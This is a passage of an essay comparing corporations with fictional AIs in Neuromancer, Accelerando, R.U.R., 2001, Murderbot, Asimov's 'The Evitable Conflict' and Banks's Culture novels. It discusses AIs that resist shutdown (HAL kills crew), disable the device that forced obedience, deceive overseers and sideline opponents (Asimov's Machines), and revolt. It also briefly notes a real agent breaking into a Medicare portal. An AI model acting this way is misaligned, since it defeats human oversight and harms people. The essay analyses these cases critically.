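Tessier-Ashpool, the company most important to the plot, is a family business that has failed to become a hive-like organization. Its members clone themselves and spend most of their time frozen, while a London law firm keeps track of who is awake. Several critics read the cloning and incest as a warning about tampering with human nature, but Pilsch (2015) argues that they overlook the corporation. In his reading, the family has corrupted the company as much as the human body, because jealousy and infighting keep the company from operating as impersonally as the zaibatsus.

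The founder, Marie-France, had planned a more efficient arrangement, in which AIs would make the company's decisions and the family would live on as parts of one lasting whole. Her husband killed her, but she had already arranged for two AIs, Wintermute and Neuromancer. Pasanek (2015), *Wintermute was hive mind, decision maker, effecting change in the world outside*, an entry in a database of metaphors for the mind, takes its title from Gibson's description of them. Neuromancer has a personality. Case guesses that Marie-France built Wintermute with a compulsion to free itself and unite with Neuromancer. Gibson in effect divides a mind in two and gives one half the qualities of a company, including the ability to decide and act without being a particular person.

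Wintermute also acts as a company does, by hiring people. Case and his colleague Molly do not know at first who employs them. Their supervisor, Armitage, is a traumatised soldier whose personality Wintermute has rebuilt. When there is no work, he sits and stares at the wall. Pilsch considers him the perfect corporate employee, and more disturbing than the family.

The law in the novel treats companies and AIs differently. Wintermute has limited Swiss citizenship, but Tessier-Ashpool owns its hardware and original software, and a special police force watches for AIs that try to become more intelligent. No comparable force stops the zaibatsus from growing. The plot also depends on a purpose that Marie-France installed and that nobody can revise after her death, whereas a company's board can amend its founder's policies.

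At the end of Gibson's *Neuromancer*, the two AIs merge, and the resulting mind finds another of its kind in the Centauri system. Pilsch concludes that people, families and corporations have all failed to become something new, and only the AI has succeeded. If Pilsch is right, Gibson thought a company was the closest people could come to such a mind, but still not very close to one.

### Companies without people in *Accelerando*

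Stross wrote about self-running companies sixteen years before he called companies slow AIs. His novel *Accelerando* (2005) collects nine linked stories, first published between 2001 and 2004, about one family living through the time when machines outgrow people. In *HADRON AGE SF (42)*, Glenn (2022) calls the novel's first hero, Manfred Macx, a "venture altruist". In the opening story, Macx helps uploaded copies of lobsters' brains escape human interference. In the next, while going through a divorce, he means to "set the companies free".

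Some of them are already free. A lawyer wakes Manfred with a call about a company called agalmic.holdings.root.184.97.AB5. Manfred has never heard of it, but he looks it up and finds that he works for it as a technical contractor. Its president, secretary and chair are three other companies with similar names, which own all its shares in equal parts. Manfred tells the lawyer that "their regulations are written in Python", a programming language.

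The joke exaggerates two ordinary features of company law. One company can own another and, in some countries, serve as its director. Every company also has rules about who may decide what. French called these rules the company's internal decision structure. If somebody writes them as a program, a computer can follow them without any staff. If the companies also own one another in a circle, a lawyer looking for the person in charge will never find one. If Bayern is right about LLCs, Manfred could set up such a circle under real American law.

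Making the law itself run as code is harder. In 2016 thousands of people put about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum network. Under its terms, the code took priority over any description of it. Someone used a flaw in the code to move out more than $50 million. The fund's terms arguably allowed this, but most of the people running the network adopted new software that returned the money. Stross's companies depend on everyone accepting what the programs decide, which the real investors stopped doing once they had lost enough money.

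In a later story, Manfred's daughter Amber uses a company's legal standing to escape her controlling mother. Because she is a child, the law gives her little say. She sells herself into slavery to a shell company in Yemen, which her father has arranged to serve her interests, and leaves for Jupiter. The company can sign contracts that neither she nor Bayern's program can.

### An economy that does not need customers

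Stross writes that the automated companies in the novel "don't understand mortality". A human founder expects to die and may want to stop making money and enjoy it first, but a program that runs a company has no such reason to stop.

By the later stories, minds descended partly from corporate software are taking the inner planets apart to build computers. The remaining humans call them the Vile Offspring. The Offspring trade through a system called Economics 2.0, which replaces money with detailed models of what each trader wants. Humans are too slow and simple to take part, and anyone who altered their mind enough to join would no longer be recognisably human. Many humans live as refugees in Saturn's atmosphere. Travellers to another star meet an alien that is a sentient pyramid scheme.

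Marszalski points out in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* that economists of every school, from Adam Smith to Marx, have seen an economy as something people do to satisfy human needs. This is no longer true of Economics 2.0, which is much like Critch and Russell's "production web". Stross wrote on his blog in 2013 that the novel only looks optimistic. He explained that competition in it has pushed capitalism so far that humans can't keep up, and he compared them to the dodo.

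The AIs in Stross's 2017 talk are slow because they consist of people. The novel's companies keep their legal standing and their drive to trade but no longer have employees, who might refuse an order or want to go home. The novel is therefore more useful than the talk to someone asking what AI will do. Stross came closer to the novel again in a 2019 lecture in Edinburgh, which *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes. He said that companies treat people as interchangeable parts, like cells in a body, and become more efficient when they replace them with machines. He thought Boeing works like an AI that follows rules, though he did not think it has a mind.

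The novel explains less about how one stage leads to the next. Stross begins it with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether a computer can think is no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim. The companies in the second story would not need to think, since simple scripts could run them. Their descendants can outwit all of humanity, but years pass between the stories, so the reader never sees how the scripts became minds. No government manages to stop the process for a while, as Minnesota did in 1933, although people still write the laws for the first few decades.

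## What fictional AIs want, and the societies they run

The automated companies in *Accelerando* keep trading because nothing in them gets tired or wants to stop. The best-known AIs in fiction are usually more like people. Each is a single character with a personal motive, such as freedom, revenge, duty, affection or boredom, which drives much of the plot. A real company probably has none of these motives, and most of the harm it does is a by-product of its business, as when an oil company warms the climate by selling fuel.

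### Robots as products and as rebels

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921). The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial workers out of synthetic living tissue. An engineer called young Rossum designed them by leaving out everything that work does not require, such as feeling happy or playing the violin. Domin, who runs the company, tells a visitor, Helena Glory, that the best worker is the cheapest one, with the fewest needs. He offers to have his typist cut open to prove that she is a robot, and she does not object, saying only that she would "cease to move".

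At this stage the danger is economic. A robot replaces two and a half workers. Its price has fallen from $10,000 to $120 in fifteen years, and it costs less than a cent an hour to run. Factories either buy robots and dismiss their staff or go bankrupt. Domin accepts this because he expects that within ten years everything will be free and nobody will have to work. Apart from the outcome Domin expects, this is much the same process that Kulveit and colleagues described a century later.

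Ten years later, the robots revolt and kill everyone except Alquist, the company's builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands, as they do. Some of them have a reason to revolt by then, because the head of research, Dr Gall, has secretly altered a few hundred robots at Helena's request. She hoped that making the robots more human would help them understand people and not hate them. One of the altered robots, Radius, tells her that he wants no master and would like to be the master of others. At the end of the play, two robots have fallen in love, and each offers to die in the other's place.

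The danger in *R.U.R.* comes first from the corporation and later from the robots themselves. Even if the robots had stayed obedient, they would have put everybody out of work, and people in the play have also stopped having children. The directors, besieged in their factory, discuss whose fault it is. Busman, the commercial director, argues that demand, not management, controls production, the same excuse Shelgrim gives in *The Octopus*. When London critics concentrated on the robots, Čapek replied that he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

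### HAL's orders and Murderbot's free time

HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. It reports a fault in a part that turns out to be working. The two astronauts who are awake discuss disconnecting HAL, and it reads their lips. It then kills one of them and three hibernating colleagues. As Bowman, the survivor, removes HAL's memory units one by one, HAL tells him it is afraid.

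The film leaves HAL's reasons partly open, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name explains them. HAL's designers built it to handle information accurately and without concealing it, but the mission's planners then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two men. The strain of doing both causes its errors. HAL has never slept, so when the men threaten to disconnect it, it takes this to mean death.

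HAL's fear is personal, but it comes from a conflict that officials created by giving HAL incompatible instructions. Companies also give their staff incompatible instructions, for example by setting a sales target that nobody can reach honestly. A bank clerk in that position can complain to a colleague or resign, but HAL cannot tell the crew about the conflict without breaking its orders, and nobody has given it a way to tell the planners.

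The narrator of Martha Wells's series *The Murderbot Diaries*, which began with *All Systems Red* in 2017, is an AI security unit, part machine and part cloned tissue. A company owns it and rents it out to guard people who survey new planets. The company buys the cheapest equipment it can and records its customers' conversations to sell the data.

The unit privately calls itself Murderbot. It has disabled the device that forced it to obey and could have used its freedom to kill people, but it prefers to watch thousands of hours of television serials. It does its job just well enough that nobody checks. When another company tries to murder its clients to keep a discovery secret, Murderbot protects them, largely because it has come to like them. Their leader buys it and offers it a home where it would legally be a citizen with a human guardian. It slips away because it does not want anyone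 else to decide what it wants.

Wells thus portrays the companies as ruthless in pursuing profit and the AI as shy and easily bored. In her plot, what happens after Murderbot's owners lose control of it also depends on its character. The corporate comparison has no equivalent, because a company whose owners lose control still has human managers and staff, and outsiders already know roughly what humans are like.

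### Four hopes and four fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, which gives a broader picture of AI fiction than a few famous characters can. It groups its findings into four hopes, each paired with a fear.

| Hope | Paired fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI will help people live much longer | Inhumanity: people will lose their identity in the process |
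| Ease: nobody will have to work | Obsolescence: nobody will need people |
| Gratification: AI will fulfil people's desires | Alienation: people will no longer need one another |
| Dominance: AI will give its owners power over others | Uprising: AI will turn against its owners |

The two sides of each pair differ in whether people feel in control. The same machine looks like a servant when they do and a threat when they do not. *R.U.R.* moves from ease to obsolescence to uprising.

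Cave and Dihal classified human hopes and fears, so their scheme does not show how many fictional AIs want revenge and how many are bored. It does suggest that fiction and the corporate comparison overlap more than readers might expect from the famous characters. Of the fears, only an uprising requires a machine whose aims conflict with its owner's. People could become obsolete, or stop needing one another, even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked. Companies could cause either by selling people what they wanted.

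For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked a sample of the British public about the eight ideas. Only two, that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life, caused more excitement than concern. Many people felt unable to influence how AI develops, and some said this was because of the power of companies and governments. So at least some of the people who worried about AI also worried about the organisations behind it.

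### Machines that plan the world economy

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), four enormous computers called the Machines plan the world's economy, each handling one region. Engineers used one computer to design a more complicated one, repeated this ten times, and can no longer check the result. There is no war, famine or mass unemployment. Companies still exist, but they follow the Machines' advice because it works, so ownership hardly matters.

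Stephen Byerley, who co-ordinates the world government, notices small errors. World Steel has made 20,000 tons too much, and a canal in Mexico is two months late. He suspects that executives who belong to the Society for Humanity, an anti-Machine movement, are ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them, and he wants to ban the Society.

Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that disobedience cannot work, because a Machine learns how each executive disobeys and allows for it. If it wants a factory to make 99,000 tons of steel, and the director always produces a tenth more than he is told to, the Machine asks for 90,000 tons. He makes 99,000 and believes he has defied it.

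If the Machines can allow for disobedience, the errors must be deliberate. Asimov's robots obey a First Law, which forbids them to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Calvin thinks the Machines apply it to humanity as a whole. In her view, destroying the Machines would hurt humanity by causing great economic disorder, so they protect themselves by quietly moving their enemies out of important jobs. One man loses his factory to a more efficient competitor and becomes an engineer there on lower pay. Another resigns after a Machine contradicts the calculations he says it gave him. When Byerley's staff ask a Machine about the steel, it answers only that "the matter admits of no explanation". Calvin believes the truth would hurt people's pride, so the First Law forbids the Machine to tell it.

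These Machines are closer to the corporate picture than HAL or Murderbot. Calvin says they "lack personality", and they defeat their opponents through bankruptcy and demotion without killing anybody. They also protect themselves for the reason Omohundro gave, which is that surviving helps them pursue another goal. That goal is much better than profit, but nobody can inspect how they interpret it. Calvin admits that they might decide humanity would be happiest with fewer people and simple farms, or in a rigid caste system, and bring that about without telling anyone.

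When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, Susan Calvin replies that it never had one, because economic and social forces it did not understand had always determined that future. This is a weak defence, because although markets have ruined many people, a market does not work out who is about to regulate it and arrange for that person to lose his job. In Asimov's world, a law like Minnesota's limit on foreclosures would pass only if the Machines agreed with it.

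In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal calls Asimov's laws "a storytelling device" and finds it slightly terrifying that a 100-page US Navy report referred to them. Many of Asimov's plots come from the laws going wrong. In this story the law works, but as a result people can no longer correct the system that serves them.

### What the Minds of the Culture want

The Culture is a civilisation of about thirty trillion people in ten science fiction books that Iain M. Banks published between 1987 and 2012. Norman, in *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, reports that it was Banks's "personal utopia". The Culture has no money, companies or formal laws. AIs called Minds run its starships and most of its artificial worlds. Banks's essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994) explains how this society is supposed to work.

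Other AIs design the Minds within broad limits. A Mind wants to live, to have experiences and to understand things, and it enjoys thinking. Banks says humans in the Culture need to feel useful, and the Minds have a wish to explore instead. Nobody exploits the machines, because a computer too simple to be conscious can do any dull job. Each human and each machine has one vote, although some ships only pretend to listen to their passengers.

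A Culture ship does not need its human crew, whose status Banks describes as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". His essay suggests several reasons why the Minds keep them. Supporting humans is almost no burden in a society without scarcity. The first AIs had to survive in space alongside humans, and their designers may have inclined them to share their makers' aims. Minds also like variety, and thirty trillion people provide a lot of it. None of these reasons gives the humans any power to insist on being kept. A company keeps staff because it needs their work, whereas only the Minds' goodwill protects the people in the Culture.

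Banks also considers a machine that turns the whole universe into copies of itself, much like the paperclip maximiser. He thinks an AI would find the idea mad and boring, and asks "where is the fun in that?" If such a machine appeared by accident, he thinks wiser beings would adjust its software and try to make friends with it.

This answer assumes that the AI can get bored. Yudkowsky feared that designers might leave out a liking for novelty, among other values, and an AI without it would see nothing wrong with another trillion copies. Banks's Minds avoid this because their designers gave them curiosity, so the essay describes successful alignment without explaining how the designers achieved it.

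Banks's opinion of markets is close to Chiang's and Stross's. He compares the market to evolution, because it tries everything and keeps what works, but calls it a blind system that cannot distinguish between matter going unused and people suffering. He thought a planned economy could be both more productive and more moral, provided the public constantly took part in setting its goals. The Culture has gone beyond planning, since it can make almost anything for almost nothing. Critics of planning would say that the Culture succeeds only because of this abundance, since planners face their hardest decisions when goods are scarce.

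### How the Culture escaped from companies

Banks explains the Culture's origin through a kind of selection. Its founders were ships and space habitats that broke away from states and "autonomous commercial concerns". A government on a planet can surround a rebel town, but a habitat in space can supply itself and move, and attacking it may destroy whatever made it worth controlling. Banks concludes that the rulers have to defeat every rebellion, because the rebels need only one success.

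The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose the rulers have a 90% chance of putting down any one revolt. Their chance of putting down ten in a row is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

and their chance of putting down fifty is about 0.005, or one in two hundred. Eventually somebody gets away. The argument works only if a free habitat stays free, which is why Banks insists on how hard it is to reconquer one.

The same reasoning counts against Banks's confidence about the self-copying machine, because the Culture fails if even one such machine escapes. Banks can reply that the defenders in his galaxy are already far stronger than anything that arises by accident, so their chance of stopping each one is much closer to certainty than 90%. That reply would not apply to a civilisation facing its first self-copying machine.

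### Heath's reading: a culture that exists to spread

In *Why the Culture Wins*, the philosopher Joseph Heath (2017) argues that Banks's main subject is how cultures evolve and that the technology is secondary.

1. In the past, a culture had to help its society survive. A people under constant attack admired courage, and an industrial society valued punctuality. Roman and Chinese culture spread because the institutions that went with them worked so well.
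2. Most countries now have a market economy and a bureaucratic state. As their institutions become alike, their cultures no longer give one of them much practical advantage over another.
3. Cultures therefore compete more and more on how well they spread. Heath uses Richard Dawkins's term "meme", an idea or habit that people copy from one another. A chain letter spreads because it persuades readers to send it on, whether or not it does them any good.
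4. In Banks's future, machines have solved every practical problem, so this is the only kind of competition left. The winner will be the culture that humanlike beings find most attractive.

The Culture offers long life, pleasure and complete freedom. Its Contact department studies less advanced civilisations and often interferes in their history so that the more decent side wins. People in the Culture consider this doing good. Heath says an outsider would see the Culture turning other societies into copies of itself, and he calls Contact the Culture's means of reproduction.

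He also argues that people in the Culture care so much about this work because spreading freedom to others gives them a purpose. They can change sex, body and skills at will and never need a job, so they have no fixed basis for choosing one life over another. Heath thinks the Culture kept fighting the Idirans, a religious empire, in a war with 851.4 billion casualties because defeat would have destroyed the belief that made life in the Culture worthwhile. He compares the Culture to the Borg, the cyborgs in *Star Trek* who absorb every species they meet, and thinks Banks tricks readers into taking the Borg's side.

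Banks, however, had written that Contact tries to help other civilisations develop their own potential and does not aim to make "miniature versions of the Culture". He also wrote that the Culture does not encourage immigration, because it looks too much like colonialism. Heath could answer that the Culture's members deceive themselves, and he quotes a character in *Use of Weapons* who suspects that they want everyone to be like them. But if denials count as self-deception, a better test of the theory would be whether the societies that Contact has helped end up more like the Culture than those it left alone.

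Heath also says that the Culture exists only to reproduce itself. This confuses what made something successful with what it wants, and the two can differ in a culture as they did in human evolution. One of Heath's readers objected that the Borg comparison fits any society that passes on its way of life, which makes it true but not very informative.

### Does selection bring the company back?

Banks removed money and companies from his utopia, but Heath's argument implies that he did not remove competition. If the Culture is common because it spreads well, then selection explains its success, and nobody has to intend it. Kuipers gave the same kind of explanation for why surviving companies fight to survive.

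Selection needs many competitors that differ, pass on their differences and do better or worse because of them. Bakeries meet these conditions fairly well, because there are thousands of them and many close each year. Banks's galaxy has only a few dozen major civilisations, so luck could explain the Culture's success as well as selection does.

Selection among the Minds themselves might be stronger, because Minds design other Minds and abundance removes the limits on copying. Suppose a thousand Minds each build just enough successors to replace themselves, while one Mind likes building and its line doubles every century. After ten centuries that line has 1,024 members, more than all the others combined, even though abundance has kept the others from going bankrupt.

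One of Heath's readers made a similar point about the Culture's humans, arguing that families who wanted many children would eventually outnumber the rest, much as the Amish population keeps growing in America. Another reader answered that this would happen only if the children kept their parents' ways, and that life in the Culture would tempt most of them not to.

Banks has a partial defence, because when an AI's personality turns out badly, the Culture offers it a redesign, a smaller role or supervised exile. If the other Minds noticed the fast-growing line early, they could use these measures to stop it. The Culture would then be deliberately restraining selection, as governments do when they break up monopolies. The corporate comparison therefore still holds in part, since even a society of friendly AIs would need some way to keep the fastest-spreading ones from taking over.

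### The works side by side

| | What it wants | Where the motive came from | One mind or many | Economic order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Nothing at first, later freedom and mastery | A company scientist's secret changes | Many robots acting together | Capitalism that stops needing workers |
| HAL | To complete the mission and stay switched on | Its design and conflicting orders | One | Hardly appears |
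| *Neuromancer* | To unite with its other half | The founder's plan | Two that become one | Conglomerates |
| Asimov's Machines | The good of humanity | The First Law, as they interpret it | Four co-operating, without personality | Companies that follow the Machines' plans |
| The Culture's Minds | Experience and understanding | Other AIs' design, perhaps also selection | Many independent minds | No money or companies |
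| *Accelerando* | To keep trading | Company rules and competition | Many, linked by ownership | A market closed to humans |
| Murderbot | Privacy, serials and the safety of people it likes | Its own tastes, once it is free | One | Rival companies and a few societies outside them |
| A real company | Usually profit, among other things | Owners, managers, law and competition | Many human minds under one set of rules | A market under law |

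In several of these stories the AI's motive is personal, but an organisation gave it that motive or made it dangerous. Readers who remember only the machine's rebellion tend to overlook the organisation's role. A researcher at Rossum's changes the robots, officials give HAL contradictory orders, and a founder of a family company plans the union of the two AIs in *Neuromancer*.

### What each picture leaves out

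A novelist needs an antagonist, such as HAL, whom Bowman can defeat by removing a few memory units. It is much harder to write a gripping scene about a program that ranks sick patients slightly wrongly, or a thousand companies that each replace a few more staff. The Royal Society, reporting on workshops it helped to hold in 2017 and 2018, found that popular stories about AI concentrate on machines with bodies and tend towards utopia or disaster. People who learn about AI from such stories may watch for hatred or a wish for freedom, and pay little attention to a system that harms strangers while doing what its owner asked. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal had a more mundane aim, which was to find figures on skin medicines.

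The corporate comparison can mislead by suggesting that an AI's aims always come from people. When a company does harm, investigators look for the people who profited and the rules that let them, and this usually works because a company does get its aims from people. An AI might pick up an aim in training that neither its developer nor its user wanted, and finding out who profited would not reveal it. The comparison also makes it easy to forget that an AI, unlike a company, might matter for its own sake. If a machine were anything like Murderbot, its owner could wrong it by renting it out.

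Language models complicate the division between the two pictures, because they learn from writing that includes many stories about rebellious robots. If developers gave a model tools and a task that resembled HAL's situation, it might play HAL's part, which would endanger the crew whether or not the model felt fear.
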